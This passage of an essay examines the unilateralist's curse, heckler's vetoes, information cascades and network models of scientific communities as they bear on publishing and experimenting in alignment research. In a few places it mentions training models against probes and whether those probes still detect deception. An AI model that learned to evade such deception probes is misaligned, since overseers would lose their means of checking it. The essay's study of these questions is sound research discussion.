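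Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the argument to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a post that all the other reviewers think harmless is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes a post that the rest of a forum considers harmful. Davis had seen people cite the curse to justify censorship, and suspected that some of them were protecting an interest group's power. A commenter replied that the reviewers can take a vote, which would save most of the good posts that a single veto would block. But someone who cites the curse to stop a project on her own authority has overlooked that it applies to her too.

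Davis also suggests letting readers correct mistakes after publication. LessWrong readers vote on posts, and the site penalises those with low scores. If someone posts a stranger's home address, most readers will see the mistake and vote the post down. This method blocks no good posts in advance. But commenters pointed out that a low score doesn't make an address private again, and that sometimes only experts can see that a post is dangerous. Those experts would have to explain the danger to everyone else, which could draw attention to it. Voting after publication therefore suits ordinary posts much better than a post explaining how to train models cheaply, because a competitor needs to read that only once.

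### Disapproval in a small field

Few people in alignment research can formally forbid a project, but a researcher who depends on a handful of employers and funders may give one up because a respected person dislikes it. This resembles a heckler's veto, the power to silence a speaker by being loudly offended. Suppose that ten respected people hear about a project worth +1 and judge it independently. The chance that at least one of them considers it harmful is 82 percent. Even if each objection has only a 50 percent chance of making the researcher give up, she abandons the project 56 percent of the time.

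Disapproval is weaker than a formal veto because it stops only people who care about it. A commenter on Davis's essay noted that after a veto at the United Nations, one country or a coalition can often take the same action anyway. The veto then makes the organisation less effective without preventing the action. If another group can run the same experiment, one researcher's decision not to run it may change only who does. Disapproval is most effective against researchers who depend on the people who disapprove for a job, a grant or access to a model.

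In the disputes over interpretability, human feedback and training on model internals, critics' disapproval did not stop people from going ahead. But those disputes became public because somebody had gone ahead or announced a plan to, so they would not include projects that people quietly dropped. The 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that such projects exist, since respondents overestimated their colleagues' opposition to work that might advance capabilities.

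### Mavericks who turned out to be right

Bostrom and colleagues concede that people might not have been better off if everyone in history had followed their principle of conformity, because much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored nearly everyone else. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the documents secret.

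In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues also discussed Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. They called this implication "embarrassing" for their argument and left the example out of the 2016 version.

One of their replies is that unilateral action may only seem to have worked well, because people remember its successes better than its failures, which may have been more common but less spectacular. This is plausible, but the record also leaves out useful discoveries that were lost because the people who made them deferred to their colleagues, and nobody knows how many there were.

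They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger vote, since many people without clearance might have wanted him to release the papers. But those people didn't know what was in them, and someone who can choose the electorate can probably find one that agrees with her. A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives a better answer. Many of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in the conduct they exposed, so they were poor judges of whether exposure would serve the common good. The case for conformity assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is doubtful both here and in Galileo's dispute with the Church.

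The 2013 paper also warns that a rule that helps groups act together helps groups that do harm. Suppose several mafia bosses run a cartel that any of them can destroy by leaving. Everyone else is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, whatever the others think. An agreement among AI companies to hide evidence that their models were dangerous would be similar. An employee who disclosed the evidence might do good even if every colleague with access to it would have voted against her. So before counting votes, a researcher needs to consider whether the voters share her aim.

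Luck is another possible explanation, since acting alone may have been a bad bet that happened to succeed. Such luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but Bostrom and colleagues reply that all those decisions may have been one bet on science and innovation. If acting alone succeeds 40 percent of the time, the chance that more than half of 100 independent cases succeed is about 2 percent. But if every case depends on whether science as a whole does good, they all succeed or fail together, and that chance is 40 percent. This reply defends the principle, but it also means that history provides very little evidence about the next case, because it contains only one result.

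Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply for alignment research is that scholars in the past may have been far too deferential to authority, so the curse partly corrected a bias against acting. They compare removing the curse while that bias remains to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. Suppose that five people all underestimate new projects by one unit and also make random errors. If each can act alone, a project worth +1 goes ahead 97 percent of the time and a project worth −1 only 11 percent of the time. If they follow a majority vote, the harmful project almost never goes ahead, but the good one goes ahead only half the time. Removing the curse therefore makes this group worse off.

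They suspect that scientists today have little or no such bias, because science rewards originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees, arguing that people still face pressure to conform, feel loyal to their friends, and risk losing funding or promotion if they dissent. Finding a better way of doing anything is also difficult, so the essay concludes that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere.

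The essay names four people who did good by acting alone, but only one fits the model well. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, opposed people with very different aims. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, is closer to a researcher who withholds a dangerous message than to one who publishes it. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis is the best example, because the colleagues who rejected his advice to disinfect their hands also wanted their patients to live. But he could test the practice on his own ward and count the deaths, which someone deciding whether to publish an alignment technique can seldom do.

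The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers there. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. A specific harm is easier to check, but in alignment research informed people disagree about what the harms are, so they can't rely on a common understanding of the danger.

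Commenters debated whether the past is a good guide. One argued that someone else would have invented the machine gun slightly later if its inventor had held back, whereas a future invention could end human history or make it permanently safer. Another replied that every age has had disruptive inventions and people who feared them, from bronze to gunpowder. That is a fair warning against panic, but people can look back only on dangers that humanity survived, so a good record so far is weak evidence that no invention could be fatal.

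### When somebody else checks later

Unilateral decisions may also have turned out well because other people caught the bad ones later. Armstrong argues that many institutions work this way. Markets encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas probably are worthless. The curse gives an entrepreneur good reason to expect failure, but society still gains when many people try. Courts, politics and academia also get useful results from people biased towards their own side.

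A later check can be nearly as effective as a vote beforehand. Suppose five people each start any project they think beneficial, and a later check stops 90 percent of harmful projects and 5 percent of good ones. A project worth −1 then gets through about 6 percent of the time, and one worth +1 gets through 95 percent. If a good project helps as much as a bad one harms, a researcher should send a project to the check whenever she thinks it has at least a 10 percent chance of being good. If she held back until she was more confident, she would mostly lose good projects.

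The same check is much less reassuring when the possible harm is extreme. If a bad project would do a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, she needs to be more than 91 percent confident before sending it on, because one harmful project in ten still gets through the check. This is one reason Armstrong does not extend his reassurance to future AI, which is also new and weakly regulated.

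Company size also matters. Regulators can usually deal with a small company's harmful product after its release. But a large technology company can reach a huge number of people at once, and regulators may find it very difficult to withdraw a popular product. Armstrong therefore wants large companies to take more care over their first judgment.

He was writing in 2016 and did not mean the AI systems of that time. A later check also helps only if it still works, which is doubtful when a company tests a model it has trained against its own probes.

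### How deference destroys the evidence it relies on

Deferring to colleagues makes sense because they may know something. But if they are also deferring, their decisions contain much less information than they seem to. Economists call this pattern an *information cascade*.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a line of work is beneficial or harmful, and both are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has a private impression that is right 75 percent of the time, and she can see what everyone before her decided but not why. She weighs this evidence correctly, and if it is evenly balanced she follows her own impression.

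The first researcher has only her own impression, so her decision reveals it. The second researcher's decision also reveals her impression, because she follows it whether it agrees with the first's or conflicts with it and leaves the evidence tied. If both decide the work is harmful, the third will reach the same conclusion even if her own impression is favourable, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third's decision, and she and everyone after her are in the same position as the third. If the first two had disagreed, their impressions would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

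The chance that two researchers are both right is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25 percent. The chance that both are wrong is 6.25 percent. In the remaining 37.5 percent of cases they disagree, and the next two decide in the same way. The probability that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.0625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.10

In a cascade, where researchers defer to those who chose before them, the group is wrong 10 percent of the time whether it has a hundred members or a thousand. If fifteen researchers instead wrote down their private impressions and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Deferring does help each researcher who joins a cascade, since she is right 90 percent of the time instead of 75, but everyone else loses the benefit of her own impression. An outsider who sees a hundred researchers avoiding the work may think the evidence against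 it is overwhelming, when it amounts to two people's impressions.

The result is different when one favourable decision is enough, as with publication. The first researcher publishes a harmful paper if her impression is misleading, which happens 25 percent of the time. If she holds back and the second researcher can see this, the second still publishes when her own impression is misleading, which adds 19 percentage points. If both hold back, nobody after them will publish. A harmful paper therefore appears 44 percent of the time however many researchers have it, compared with 99 percent when fifteen act on their own impressions. A good paper goes unpublished 6 percent of the time. Visible restraint therefore protects against the curse, but the outcome depends on the first two researchers' impressions.

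Cascades are not always permanent. Zollman (2025) notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that a group will eventually reach the right answer if some of its members may get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier decisions. In alignment research, a convincing experiment could provide such evidence. But laboratory studies that Zollman reviews suggest that people may still be slow to respond. In one, participants did not always follow stronger evidence that should have been enough to break the cascade.

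These studies largely confirmed that groups waste much of the information their members have, but individuals behaved less predictably. Some followed their own information when they should in theory have followed the crowd, which gave the people after them something new to learn from. Others made the problem worse by failing to realise that decisions late in a cascade carry little information. A researcher who says "my own impression is favourable, but I am holding back because the others did" avoids both problems, since her colleagues can see which part of her decision is new evidence.

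Well-connected people can also have too much influence. In two experiments that Zollman cites, when people exchanged estimates, their final answers were biased towards the first guesses of those with the most connections. This bias is useful if the best-connected people are also the most reliable, but otherwise it is harmful. If many alignment organisations consult the same few people, their decisions will agree more often than their staff's own judgments would.

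It is hard to tell how much alignment researchers defer to one another. They disagree about some things, such as training on model internals, but such a disagreement can come from two cascades, with people on each side following its respected founders. To measure deference, a survey would have to ask researchers what they thought before hearing their colleagues' views and what evidence had changed their minds.

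### Groups that share less

Shared experimental results can mislead a group, as shared opinions can. Everyone can judge the evidence for herself, but researchers also decide which experiments to run. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better. Before any experiments, they put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who think it probably is better test it, while the other two work on the old one.

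Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests count slightly against it. Each result was 40 percent likely if the new treatment is better and 60 percent likely if it is worse. When all four researchers hear both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. All of them now prefer the old treatment, and because working on it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. When the new treatment is better, this happens 16 percent of the time. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at 56 percent and run another test.

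Zollman then simulated groups in which each scientist saw only her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. In one arrangement, the scientists formed a ring with two neighbours each. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. A third was a ring plus one central member whose results all the others could see. The new method was better, but each scientist started with a random degree of confidence in it. In each round, she used whichever method she thought better and then revised her confidence. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times, and a run ended when everyone had given up the new method or everyone was more than 99.99 percent sure that it was better.

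The ring found the right answer most often, while the group that shared everything was much faster but found it least often. Zollman also tested every possible network of six scientists. These networks succeeded about 80 to 90 percent of the time, and those with fewer connections generally did better. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists switched methods in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discouraged only part of the group, so someone was still testing the new method when better results arrived.

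Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage depends on how hard the question is. In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, so a scientist could easily draw the wrong conclusion even from 1,000 trials a round. When they raised the new method's success rate to 51 percent, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable than full sharing in groups of ten. At 52.5 percent and above, they found no difference.

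The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. If a round took a month, the fully connected group would settle the question in less than two years and the ring in about 165. Sharing less helped most when a small group had little data and was comparing two nearly equal methods.

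Alignment research may sometimes meet these conditions. A few groups may be working on a method, experiments are often small, and it may be hard to tell whether the method improves safety at all. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real scientific communities resemble which model. Zollman's 2025 review describes an experiment with human participants in which a partly connected group made smaller errors than one in which everybody communicated with everybody else. This is a reason to let groups keep different opinions for a while, but not to hide results for years.

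In these models, a scientist who persists with an inferior method wastes time and gets worse results herself, whereas in a unilateralist situation her persistence may harm everyone. The benefit of keeping a doubtful project alive therefore has to be larger than the damage it could do in the meantime.

### When stopping the work stops the learning

A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* proposed a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under this approach, people would form their own views of the world and argue freely, but combine several people's views before doing anything important. Bostrom and colleagues' idea of moral deference is similar. It should prevent cascades as long as researchers tell one another their private impressions.

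Zollman's medical researchers show a problem with this advice. All four could keep their own opinions and state them honestly, but once nobody is testing the new treatment, they get no new evidence and their disagreement remains. A researcher often forms her judgment by doing the work. She may have to train a model against a probe to learn whether the probe still detects deception in it. If she has to stop because most of her colleagues expect the method to do harm, she loses her best chance of finding out whether they are right.

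A group can avoid this by voting on the experiment separately from the use of its results. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a training method is worth +1 and a 60 percent chance that it is worth −1. Using it has an expected value of −0.2, so the group is right not to use it yet. An experiment on a small model would give the correct answer 75 percent of the time. If the group uses the method only after a favourable result, it gains 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.75 and loses 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.25, for an expected value of 0.30 − 0.15, or +0.15. The experiment is therefore worth running if it does less than 0.15 of harm itself.

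This works only if the group can still reject the method afterwards, and the critics of training on model internals doubted that it could. Suppose there is a probability q that, once the experiment has been run, companies will use the method whatever the result. The expected value is then 0.15 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × q, which is negative if q is above about 43 percent. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore disagree about running the experiment if only one of them trusts the companies to hold off when the result is bad.

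Theoretical work depends less on publication than experimental work does, because one person can follow an argument to its end without building anything. MIRI's policy of keeping most results private relied on this.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an essay on the costs of caution, quotes someone who had followed MIRI's approach. This person had feared that if MIRI's researchers discussed their work with others in alignment, the researchers' way of thinking would spread through the field to OpenAI and speed up AI development there. They later thought they had lacked enough evidence for that belief and "should have shared more". This is a rare first-hand report that restraint went too far, though one person's regret doesn't show that the policy was wrong overall.

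### Fear of doing harm

The same essay claims that the alignment community is "becoming paralyzed" because almost anything can look like a way to speed up AI. It objects to people individually avoiding jobs, topics or publications, but not, in principle, to slowing AI through governments or agreements between companies. It argues that individual withdrawal slows AI only slightly, while leaving fewer people inside AI companies who worry about the risks and depriving alignment researchers of one another's results. Work that gets close to a real solution will probably also explain something about how to build powerful systems, so people who avoid all work that could advance capabilities may avoid the most useful research.

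The author also suggests why cautious people might misjudge projects. They fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better, and feel more responsible for what they do than for what they leave undone. When a project's effects are indirect and uncertain, they readily believe in possible harms but demand proof of benefits. If that is right, alignment researchers resemble the timid group in the earlier calculation, and urging them to defer more would mostly block good projects.

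The essay's evidence for paralysis is thin. It quotes prominent people who advise caution, but does not show how many researchers followed their advice. The survey by Berg and colleagues is evidence against paralysis, because respondents generally rejected the idea that alignment researchers should avoid any work that might advance capabilities. The most vocal people may have been more cautious than the rest of the field.

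One commenter thought the essay exaggerated and preferred to weigh each case separately. He sometimes withholds an idea that could be important if correct, when he expects that people building AGI would have to discover it anyway. Once someone else publishes it, he can discuss it freely. He considered this a clear gain, but until then other alignment researchers can't build on the idea. He also found these decisions stressful and said he would never know whether he had decided correctly. Even a sensible case-by-case policy therefore takes time and attention away from research.

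Restraint may burden newcomers the most. Neel Nanda thought their worry about advancing capabilities was excessive and unproductive. A first project is valuable mainly because the newcomer learns how to do research and finds out whether she enjoys it.

Suppose one such project in a thousand would do serious harm, and fear stops a hundred newcomers from starting one. The chance that this prevents any serious harm is about 10 percent, but all hundred newcomers lose the experience. Some of them might later have become the independent reviewers the field lacks. A newcomer who never runs an experiment because more senior people might disapprove also has little basis for her own opinion, so when asked whether a project is dangerous, she will probably repeat the senior people's view.
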